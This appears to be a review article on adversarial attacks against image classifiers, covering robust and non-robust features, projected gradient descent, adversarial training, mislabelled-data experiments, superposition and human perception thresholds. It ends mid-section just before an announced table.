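# Human Perception of Adversarial Changes to Robust and Non-Robust Image Features

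## Robust features, non-robust features and three ways a change can be perceived

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, usually with a confidence score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, computed to change the label the classifier assigns. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a "hardly perceptible" change could make a neural network misclassify an image, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different images.

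Many papers have since tried to explain why classifiers respond to such changes. One influential account divides the patterns a classifier can use into robust features, which survive an attack, and non-robust features, which do not. These definitions do not refer to a human observer, so they do not imply that changes to non-robust features are invisible to people or that changes to robust features are always noticed, though readers often draw both conclusions. Only experiments on people can show whether those conclusions are true.

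### One attacked image and its budget

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known attacked image, a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With a faint pattern added, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

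The perturbation is the added pattern, calculated by subtracting the original image from the attacked one, value by value. A digital colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, normally as whole numbers from 0 to 255 (grey levels) or rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. No value in the panda photograph moved by more than 0.007 on the scale GoogLeNet uses internally, which Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow adds in a later note, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit image used for publication. The published "gibbon" file therefore did not contain the perturbation, so nobody looking at it could have seen the change, and the picture is poor evidence about human eyesight. A change that does survive in a saved file can be nearly as small. *Towards Evaluating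 the Robustness* (2016) describes fooling Inception v3, another ImageNet network, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Experimenters cap the size of the perturbation at a budget, usually written ε. Interpreting ε requires knowing the norm, which is a rule for combining many separate changes into one size. The two most common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ℓ2, the square root of the summed squared changes. The ℓ2 norm therefore grows with both the number of values changed and the size of each change.

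A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. The square root of that, about 388, converts between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms when every value changes by the same amount. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale lets each value change by up to 8 grey levels, and if all of them change by that much, the ℓ2 norm is 388 × 8/255, or 12.2. An ℓ2 norm of 3 on the same scale is a root-mean-square change of 3/388 per value, or about 2 grey levels, and an ℓ2 norm of 30 is about 20 grey levels. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can also concentrate the change, for example by turning a small patch from black to white.

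| ℓ2 norm, 0–1 scale, 224 × 224 image | Spread evenly over the image | Packed into a patch turned from black to white |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | about 2 grey levels per value | 3 pixels |
| 12.2 | 8 grey levels per value | about 7 × 7 pixels |
| 30 | about 20 grey levels per value | about 17 × 17 pixels |

All three patches would exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, since each changes some values by 255 levels. Image size matters too. On the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ℓ2 norm of 3 works out at nearly 14 grey levels per value, seven times as much as on the larger image. A paper that counts pixel values from 0 to 255 would report the same norm as 765. Comparing two studies by their ε alone can therefore be misleading.

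Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that linearity alone can explain why a network reacts to a change of one grey level. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the total shifts by ε times the number of values times the average size of a weight. For 150,528 values changed by one grey level each, the shift is about 590 times the average weight. Changing a single value of average weight from black to white shifts the total by just one average weight. Random noise of the same size as the attack barely changes the total, because its effects on the total cancel on average.

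### Computing the perturbation, and training against it

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with a gradient in place of the weights. The loss is a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε along the signs of that gradient. Projected gradient descent, the attack that much of the later work uses, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it in essentially this form:

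xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss, α the step size and Π a projection back into the permitted set. The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss. The attacker starts from the original image or a random point within the budget, computes the gradient, moves every pixel value by α in the direction that increases the loss, returns any value that exceeds the budget to its limit, and repeats until the loss stops rising. For example, suppose a pixel value is 120, the ℓ∞ budget is 8 grey levels and each step is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is within the budget. Values must also remain valid pixel intensities, as the review *Adversarial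 Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, so the attacker clips them to the range from 0 to 255. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label subtracts the gradient of the loss for that label instead of adding the gradient for the correct one.

Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone does much better. The end points lay far apart, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. Perturbations that fool a model equally well can therefore be quite different patterns, and they may not be equally easy to see.

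A standard model is a classifier trained only on unaltered images. A robust model has had adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, with δ as the perturbation, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images using the current model, then updates the parameters on the attacked versions. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. It cut the error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. The resistance applies to the kind and size of change used in training and does not necessarily extend to larger or different changes.

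A threat model specifies what the attacker may do, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Mądry and colleagues choose the set of permitted changes "so that it captures perceptual similarity between images". They use the ℓ∞ norm, a limit on how much each pixel may change, as a stand-in for how similar the images look to people, and name better measures of similarity as a direction for future research.

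### What makes a feature robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the definitions that most later work uses in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1 (say cat and dog), and define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. The number might measure how furry the picture is, or it might be a weighted sum of pixel values that nobody could put into words.

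A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, that is, if for some ρ above zero

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over images drawn from the data. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of each image, so that for some γ above zero

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful but fails that second test, because an attacker working within the budget can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

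Robustness in this sense depends on the perturbation budget, ε. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that for linear features, the correlation under attack equals the ordinary correlation minus ε times a constant that measures how easily a perturbation moves the feature. Every useful linear feature is therefore robust under a small enough budget and non-robust under a large enough one. Robustness also depends on the data, since a green background may predict "frog" in one collection of photographs but not in another. The definition averages over images, so it guarantees nothing about any single image. A feature that an attacker can reverse on one image in six is still robust if it stays predictive enough on the other five.

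These formulas do not refer to people, but the abstract by Ilyas and colleagues describes non-robust features as "highly predictive, yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Elsewhere, their paper uses the word "imperceptible", which *Natural Jammers* (2026) still uses when it describes their account. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) instead describes them as generally not recognisable or interpretable by humans. These words differ in meaning, since static on a television screen, for example, is incomprehensible but perceptible.

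The definition also includes features that people may be able to understand, which conflicts with the "(thus)". Goh gives the example of a feature that mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The robust part makes the mixture correlate with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the fragile part. The mixture therefore counts as non-robust, even though its only informative part may be obvious to a person. Ilyas and colleagues accept this point about their formal definition, but reply that such mixtures could not have produced their main experimental result, in which classifiers learned from relabelled attacked images. Goh calls it an open problem to find a definition that separates these mixtures from the features that could produce that result.

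A successful attack also does not have to rely on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacked images "adversarial bugs" if they exploit quirks of a particular model and do not directly use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for this possibility in a footnote. The fact that an image fools a classifier is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about which features have changed.

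### Ten thousand weak clues and one strong one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the distinction with a toy model in which each example has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with variance one and a mean shifted very slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features, a shift of 0.03 is enough for the paper's argument.

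The sign of any one weak feature matches the label about 51.2% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Averaging 10,000 independent weak features reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. For an example with label +1, the average is centered at 0.03, three standard deviations above zero, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on this average and largely ignore the strong feature, which is right only 95% of the time.

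An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, on the scale where the strong feature is ±1, shifts every number by 0.06 against the label. The average of the weak features moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. Where the strong feature was right, it moves from 1 to 0.94 and still has the right sign.

The perturbation changed both kinds of feature by the same amount, but reversed only the non-robust one. The phrase "alters non-robust features" therefore refers only to the features whose correlations flip, not to every feature that changes. Whether an observer would notice the strong feature at 0.94 depends on how finely they can tell values apart, which the model doesn't specify.

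Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the attack budget, ε. Under attack, the expected value of the weak features' average is 0.03 minus ε, so the average is robust for budgets below 0.03. The strong feature's correlation with the label is 0.9 (95% right minus 5% wrong), so it stays robust up to a budget of 0.9. Between 0.03 and 0.9, only the strong feature is robust. At a budget of 0.02 both are robust, but the attack still raises the share of examples on which the weak average has the wrong sign from about 0.14% to about 16%.

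Tsipras and colleagues use the model to prove a trade-off between accuracy with and without an attack. Any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered examples from this data has at most 19% accuracy under an attack with this budget. They also prove, for a linear classifier and a slightly larger lean, that adversarial training yields a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Real images may not divide so neatly, but *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gives its synthetic data a similar structure, with few robust features of high amplitude and many non-robust ones of low amplitude.

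*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply to its commentators, shows with an example that "one can encode robust features within small perturbations". Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker has a budget of 0.1. The feature is robust. If each image gets a random new label, the feature has no correlation with the new labels. If the attacker then shifts each image by 0.1 towards its new label, the feature's values become 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The feature is still positive for cats and negative for dogs, but it now has a correlation of 0.1 with the new labels, which is enough for a classifier to learn from. The definitions leave open whether the human visual system can detect such a faint trace.

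### Detection, choice bias and category change

"Can people see the perturbation?" runs together questions that need different experiments.

Detection means noticing that someone has altered the image, which an observer can do without knowing the alteration's purpose. Choice bias is a shift in people's answers towards the attacker's target label, and it can occur in people who don't notice the alteration. Experimenters usually test for it with a forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of the labels offered. Category change means that the observer, like the classifier, names a different object from the one in the original image, such as a dog instead of a cat.

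The digits that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked show that people can detect a change without seeing a different category. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, the attack raised the error to 99%. That budget is about 64 grey levels, and people would almost certainly notice such a change on digits that are nearly pure black and white. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues remark that people read the images without difficulty, and that the perturbation does not look related to 3s or 7s. Tsipras and colleagues expect people to be "invariant" to small pixel changes, but this could mean either that people don't notice the change or that they still name the same category. Someone who sees static all over a photograph and still answers "panda" is invariant in the second sense, which is the one that matters for classification.

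Choice bias is easy to confuse with loss of image quality. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) cites an experiment in which attacked images, shown for 60 to 70 milliseconds, lowered people's accuracy by about 10%. This drop alone doesn't establish a bias, because noise that merely hid the animal in the image would also lower accuracy. An experimenter has to show that the attack moves people's answers towards the attacker's target more than some other change of the same size would.

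Detection also depends on what the observer can compare the image with. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the original and attacked images as looking like two identical pictures, which is a claim about a pair. Outside the laboratory, people mostly see one image without the original. If every value in a photograph is raised by 8 grey levels, an observer who flips between the two versions may well spot the difference, but an observer shown only the brighter one sees an ordinary photograph. If half the values are instead raised by 8 levels and the rest lowered by 8 in a fine chequerboard, the change has the same ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 and ℓ2 norm of 12.2, ignoring clipping at black and white. But an observer may notice the chequerboard on a patch of clear sky without seeing the original.

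Experiments on people can therefore be sorted by the kind of feature an attack exploits and by whether observers notice the change. The kind of feature is hard to establish, because every perturbation changes robust and non-robust features together and nobody can identify them directly from an image. The usual proxy is the guide model, the model whose gradients the attacker followed. A standard guide model relies heavily on non-robust features, so perturbations computed from it tend to exploit them. A robust guide model has learned to do without non-robust features, so an attacker has to change the features it still uses to change its output.

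If the common assumption were right, only two cells of the following grid would ever have entries: non-robust and unnoticed, robust and noticed.

| | Observers do not notice | Observers notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack works mainly through non-robust features | The panda, altered by less than its published file could record | Digits at ℓ∞ 0.25 (0–1 scale), grainy but legible |
| Attack works mainly through robust features | The cat-and-dog feature nudged by 0.1, if observers miss a nudge of that size | Photographs altered by up to ℓ2 40 (0–1 scale) using a robust guide model, which can resemble another class |

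The last entry comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who gave the attack 40 times the ℓ2 budget they had used in training, or roughly 26 grey levels per value on a 224 × 224 image. They write that when they used a standard guide model with the same budget, the results looked like noisy versions of the original. The same budget therefore produced an apparent category change with one guide model and only noise with the other. Two of the four entries are calculations and two are researchers' descriptions of their own figures, so none comes from a trial with observers.

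## Splitting a dataset into robust and non-robust features

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues set out to show that ordinary photo collections contain both robust and non-robust features, and that a classifier can learn to label real photographs from the non-robust ones alone. Nobody can pick such features out of an image by hand, so the researchers used trained networks to do it. They built altered training sets from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with categories grouped into nine classes such as dog, bird and insect. They then trained new classifiers on the altered images and tested them on the original test images. If a classifier does well on this test, the patterns left in its training set must also predict labels in real photographs.

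### Rebuilding images through a robust model

The first construction needs a robust model, which Ilyas and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet (0–1 scale). The last layer but one of such a network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation, and the final layer computes the label from weighted sums of those numbers. Ilyas and colleagues count each number as one feature that the model uses. For every training image x, they searched for a new image xᵣ with nearly the same representation:

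minimise over xᵣ the distance ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂

where g is the function that turns an image into its representation. Suppose x is a dog. The search starts from a randomly chosen training image, say a ship, and changes its pixel values by gradient descent until the robust model's representation of it is close to that of the dog. This took 1,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on Restricted ImageNet. The result goes into the new training set with the label "dog". Any trace of the ship that survives is useless for predicting the label, because the starting image was a random draw. In principle, only the features the robust model uses remain predictive. The search has no budget, so the new image may differ from the ship by any amount as long as its pixel values stay valid.

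As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard model in place of the robust one. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered test images | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
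| Rebuilt through a robust model | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt through a standard model | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The classifier in the third row was trained without attacked images, yet it withstood nearly half of the attacks at the smaller budget. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability to attack comes partly from the data, not only from how a network is trained. The control images tend to look like the starting picture, so images that looked like ships, frogs and trucks but were labelled "dog" helped teach a network to recognise real dogs.

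The third row is still far below the second. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a mismatch between the rebuilt images and ordinary ones, because the same classifier scored 62.49% at a budget of 0.25 on unseen test images rebuilt in the same way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives a different explanation. It measured what the robust dataset contains and found non-robust features still in it, so the 2019 claim to have "effectively" removed them was too strong. The paper also repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 61.6% accuracy under attack, and standard training on the robust dataset gave 2.0%. These figures are compatible with those in the table, because an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, about seven times the table's 0.25. The finding that changing the training images alone can make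 a classifier more robust still holds, at least against small perturbations.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

The second construction is better known. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class and computed a perturbation that made a standard guide model assign that class. They then saved the perturbed image with the target class as its label. The ℓ2 budgets were again 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. Spread evenly across an image, a perturbation of either size would change each colour value by about 2 grey levels, assuming the ImageNet images are 224 × 224.

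They made two versions. In one, the target class was random, so the visible content of a picture gave no information about its label. In the other, every class received the label of the next class on the list. Every CIFAR-10 dog became a "frog", for example, and a classifier that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero on the real test. Both versions produced classifiers that worked on unaltered photographs with their correct labels:

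| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is harder to state, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that make up its nine classes are dog breeds. Unless the test set has equal numbers of each class, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. The altered labels would not teach a network to favour "dog", but it is still safer to reason from the CIFAR-10 figures.

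The classifier may have learned partly from faint traces of robust features, like the 0.1 nudge to the cat-and-dog feature. Goh measured this leakage for the random-label version and found that it could explain a small part of the accuracy. In the next-class version, the original object's robust features are at full strength and point to the wrong answer, so the leakage would have to outweigh them. The 43.7% accuracy in that version is therefore stronger evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3% in the random-label version.

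As a further control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the next-class perturbations from a robust guide model instead of the standard one. The resulting classifier labeled only 5.8% of the real test images correctly and gave 65.5% of them the next class's label, calling dogs frogs, for example. It had therefore learned from the visible objects. The classifier trained with the standard guide model gave the next class's label to only 16.2% of the images. The two training sets had the same visible objects, wrong labels and perturbation budget, so the opposite results came from the choice of guide model.

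Ilyas and colleagues report no test with human observers. They write that "humans still recognize the original class" and that the attacked images are nearly indistinguishable from the originals, and they print samples. At 2 grey levels per value, few people would doubt that an attacked dog still looks like a dog, so it is reasonable to assume that the perceived category did not change. The experiment did not test whether observers would detect the alteration, or lean towards "frog" if they had to guess.

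Their abstract calls non-robust features "incomprehensible" to humans, but they infer this from how small the perturbations are and how much they look like noise. The comparison with people is also uneven, since the network learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples and people were given none. The experiment does establish that patterns people ordinarily overlook can predict the labels of real photographs well enough to train a classifier. In a threat model, a perturbation budget too small to change the object people see can therefore still be large enough to add patterns that a network associates with a different label.

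### Repeating the experiment

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reproduced both versions of the mislabelled-data result, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extended the random-label version to five medical tasks, on images including CT, X-ray, ultrasound and tissue slides. In the medical experiments, the experimenters took the 32 × 32 pixel training images that a standard model classified correctly and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then relabelled the attacked images with the target class and trained a fresh network on them.

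They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. On tissue slides (PathMNIST), the model trained only on non-robust features reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on the original images and adversarially trained models both did better, though on the X-rays the adversarially trained model was only about two points ahead, at 83.68%.

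The same study measured what non-robust features contribute in ordinary use. On the tissue slides, a standard model scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. When the experimenters blurred the test images, added noise or otherwise degraded them, the robust model did better, scoring 45.78% against 24.89% for the standard model. A hospital that changes its scanner might therefore prefer the robust model, although the study used artificial corruptions and did not test images from another hospital.

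The paper says the relabelled images would look unchanged but mislabelled to a trained radiologist, but it reports no radiologist's assessment of them. Such an assessment matters more for medical images than for pictures of frogs and dogs, because a specialist may use faint texture that a lay observer would ignore. The study also used only random labels, so some leakage of robust features may have raised its scores.

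Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of their result has needed more revision than the result itself. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* compared the attacked network with four others of the same design, trained from different random starting points, to estimate how many attacks work through real features of the data and how many are adversarial bugs. If a perturbation changes the four networks' combined output about as much as a real change of class would, it has probably altered features they all learned from the data. If their combined output hardly changes, the perturbation probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

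On CIFAR-10, a large share of the successful attacks at small budgets were quirks of this kind, while most of those at larger budgets used shared features. When the experimenters flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the attacked images, ordinary attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the attacks built to fool only one network went back to the correct label. The method assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn much the same features, which the authors expect to be false for some network designs and datasets. Even so, "features, not bugs" now seems to describe the larger attacks but fits the smallest ones poorly.

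Non-robust features are also useful only on average. *Natural Jammers* compared standard and robust networks on the 50,000 unaltered validation images of ImageNet. In one pair of ResNet-50 networks, the standard model alone classified 10.0% of the images correctly, and the robust model alone classified 4.3% correctly. The paper attributes the standard model's errors on that 4.3% to non-robust cues that point away from the correct label. After fine detail was filtered out of those images, the standard model classified 31.8% of them correctly.

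That figure probably overstates the effect. The images were in the group because the standard model had failed on them, so almost any alteration could be expected to correct some of those failures. Trimming 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but a similar number of new failures replaced them. The paper interprets this turnover as non-robustness moving from image to image. Roughly the same turnover would also occur if the model had only narrowly failed on many of the images.

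### Robust and non-robust features share patterns

The 2019 experiments treat robust and non-robust features as separable. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) asked whether they are in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. A non-robust feature might respond to an artefact of the dataset that is unrelated to the animal in the picture. Or it might respond to a small part of something people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which looks like noise when a perturbation reproduces it without the rest of the dog.

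Their test combined the two constructions. They trained a classifier on the mislabelled images, so it should have learned only non-robust features, and tested it on images rebuilt through a robust model, which should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the classifier would do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, the classifier trained on random labels got 21.4% to 23.4% right, depending on the robustness of the model used to rebuild the images. The classifier trained on shifted labels, which make the visible content misleading, got 11.1% to 14.3%.

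Springer and colleagues regard the shifted-label figure as a lower bound on the overlap, because any robust features the classifier had learned should have pushed it below chance. It beat chance by only one to four points. The margin was wider on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the figure was 21.8% to 24.4%, but that dataset uses the same uneven categories as Restricted ImageNet, so its true baseline is uncertain.

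The later finding that rebuilt images still contain non-robust features suggests that the classifier may instead have recognised non-robust features that the robust model failed to filter out. That would weaken the test as proof of entanglement, but it wouldn't support a clean division between the two kinds of feature, since the only known way to isolate robust features would also let non-robust ones through. Springer and colleagues limit their conclusion to "at least some" non-robust features, which seems about right for the evidence.

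In a second experiment in the same paper, Springer and colleagues computed perturbations from a very slightly robust model, trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of about 1/16. These perturbations made other standard networks predict the target label far more often than perturbations of the same permitted size from a standard model did. They explain this by arguing that slightly robust features are the ones different networks share. A guide model's robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and sorting attacks into "robust guide" and "standard guide" hides the range in between.

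### Recognisable shapes in averaged perturbations

If perturbations contain fragments of recognisable things, it should be possible to make those fragments visible. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* attempted this by averaging the perturbations that many networks produce for the same photograph. The hypothesis was that a single perturbation looks like static because the gradients of any one network are noisy and each network has learned only some of the relevant features. Averaging should cancel the noise and fill in the missing features.

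The experimenters took 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes. For each photograph, they made ten slightly noisy copies per network, attacked them on 270 networks, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as success. The experimenters amplified the averaged perturbations to make them visible and showed them to people without the photographs. Twelve participants labelled each quarter of the set, choosing from the 20 class names. After the best and worst scorer in each group were excluded, the remaining participants named the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

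VGG-16, which was not used to make the perturbations, correctly classified 56.0% of the same averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those computed from a single network. The experimenters lacked the resources to show people the single-network perturbations, so the claim that averaging made the shapes recognisable to people is based on VGG-16's scores and the printed examples.

The participants were recognising the object that the attack was meant to suppress. The averaged perturbation for a photograph of a shark looks like a negative of the shark, so adding it to the photograph lowers the shark's contrast. Averaging also strengthened the attack. With every value changed by 0.02 on the 0–1 scale, about 5 grey levels, perturbations from a single network cut the mean accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while averaged ones cut it to 13.2%. Accuracy was 32.2% to 37.0%, depending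 on the attack method, when the averaged perturbation was confined to the object's outline and interior, and 60.6% to 69.0% when it was confined to the background, a somewhat larger area.

These numbers make it hard to maintain that perturbations are meaningless to people in principle. They are much weaker evidence about what people perceive in an attacked photograph, where the pattern is faint and overlaps the object it resembles. A recognisable silhouette could also appear because networks are most sensitive to pixels on the object, whichever features they use there. The contour test does not rule this out, because it shows where the attack works without showing what it alters.

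The paper offers its finding as a partial explanation of the 2019 mislabelled-data result, arguing that the perturbations contained recognisable features of the target class. The evidence for this is weaker, because it would require targeted attacks to add features of the new class, and the authors found this effect subtler than the masking of the old one. Their examples are pairs of similar animals, such as a Siamese cat that gains a tiger's stripes and orange fur, or a hen whose crest grows larger and redder. When the classes were far apart, the networks made the change in different ways, which tended to cancel out when averaged. Nobody asked participants to name the target class. Ilyas and colleagues had used a single guide model for each dataset, without averaging.

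### Many features in few dimensions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute the fragility to how a network stores its features. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer with n numbers can represent many more than n features by giving each feature a direction in the layer's space and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are active at once. An active feature also slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own, and the network learns to filter out activations below some threshold.

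An attacker can add these small activations together. Suppose 80 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each one adds only 0.005 to "dog", but together they add 0.4, which may be enough to pass the threshold. The 80 features don't have to be related to dogs or to one another. This would explain why a perturbation looks like noise even if a person could recognise each feature on its own.

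Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when pairs of features were represented in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features represented per dimension.

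The measures for ResNet18, a real image classifier, were only indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a layer's activity into separate features, reconstructed the activity of its robust versions more accurately, as expected if fewer features overlapped. In the network's last stage, images attacked by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did.

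The superposition account conflicts with the 2019 one over where the weakness lies. For Ilyas and colleagues, a non-robust feature is a fragile pattern in the data, and a network that uses it becomes fragile too. Under superposition, even a sturdy, recognisable feature can become easy to attack because of the other features that overlap with it in a particular network. Attacks transfer between networks, which seems to support the 2019 account, but superposition could also explain this. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found, in experiments on toy models and vision transformers (a newer type of image network), that correlations and sparsity in the data shape how features overlap. Networks trained on the same photographs could therefore share weak points even if the photographs contain no fragile pattern.

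Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so they cannot estimate how much of the network's adversarial vulnerability superposition causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary, since an attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation.

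## How large a change must be before people notice it

Many researchers use the norm of a perturbation to measure whether people will overlook it. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms. About half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

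Sen and colleagues then measured how well distance measures match human perception. They took a photograph x₀ and a fixed pattern of change v, called a direction, and showed people x₀ + a·v at increasing strengths a. The just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change along a direction that an average observer notices. If a distance measure matches human perception, the just noticeable images in all directions must be the same distance from the original. Researchers can test this prediction without knowing the right budget.

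### Turning up a change until it shows

The three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, are familiar from papers on attacks. At 299 × 299 pixels, each has 268,203 colour values. Sen and colleagues designed eight of the ten directions by hand. Each moves every value in a chosen set the same amount towards mid-grey, raising values below 128 and lowering the others. Two of these directions change a single red value. Two change 288 red values, either scattered at random or placed around the animal's eyes. The other four change all three colours of 96 random pixels, of an 8 × 12 rectangle in the centre, of a 101 × 101 square, or of the whole picture. The last two of the ten directions came from attacking Inception v3, a standard model, one with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and the other with projected gradient descent.

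Participants strengthened the change with the right arrow key and weakened it with the left. They submitted the image as soon as it looked different from the original, without knowing what kind of change to look for or how strong it was. Each press moved the hand-made changes by one grey level. For the attacks, each press added an ℓ2 norm of 127.5 on the 0–255 scale, which is about a quarter of a grey level per value if the change is spread evenly.

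Four of the 34 trials were meant to catch people who clicked through without looking. In these trials the image stayed the same until step 20, when it became very noisy. Sen and colleagues kept only the participants who submitted between steps 18 and 22 on all four. That left 42 of the 68 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These participants were probably more attentive than the general public.

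Participants who saw no difference in a hand-made change, even at 128 grey levels, could give up on the trial, which showed only that their threshold was above 128. Participants gave up on 13.2% of all trials, but on about half of those with a single red value. Sen and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. The first drops the abandoned trials and takes the median of the remaining thresholds, which makes a nearly invisible change seem easier to see than it was. The second counts each abandoned trial as an infinite threshold and takes the first quartile, the strength at which a quarter of the participants had noticed the change.

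### Equal norms, unequal visibility

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the same experiment, gives medians for several of the panda's directions. The ℓ2 norms in the last column are calculated from those medians.

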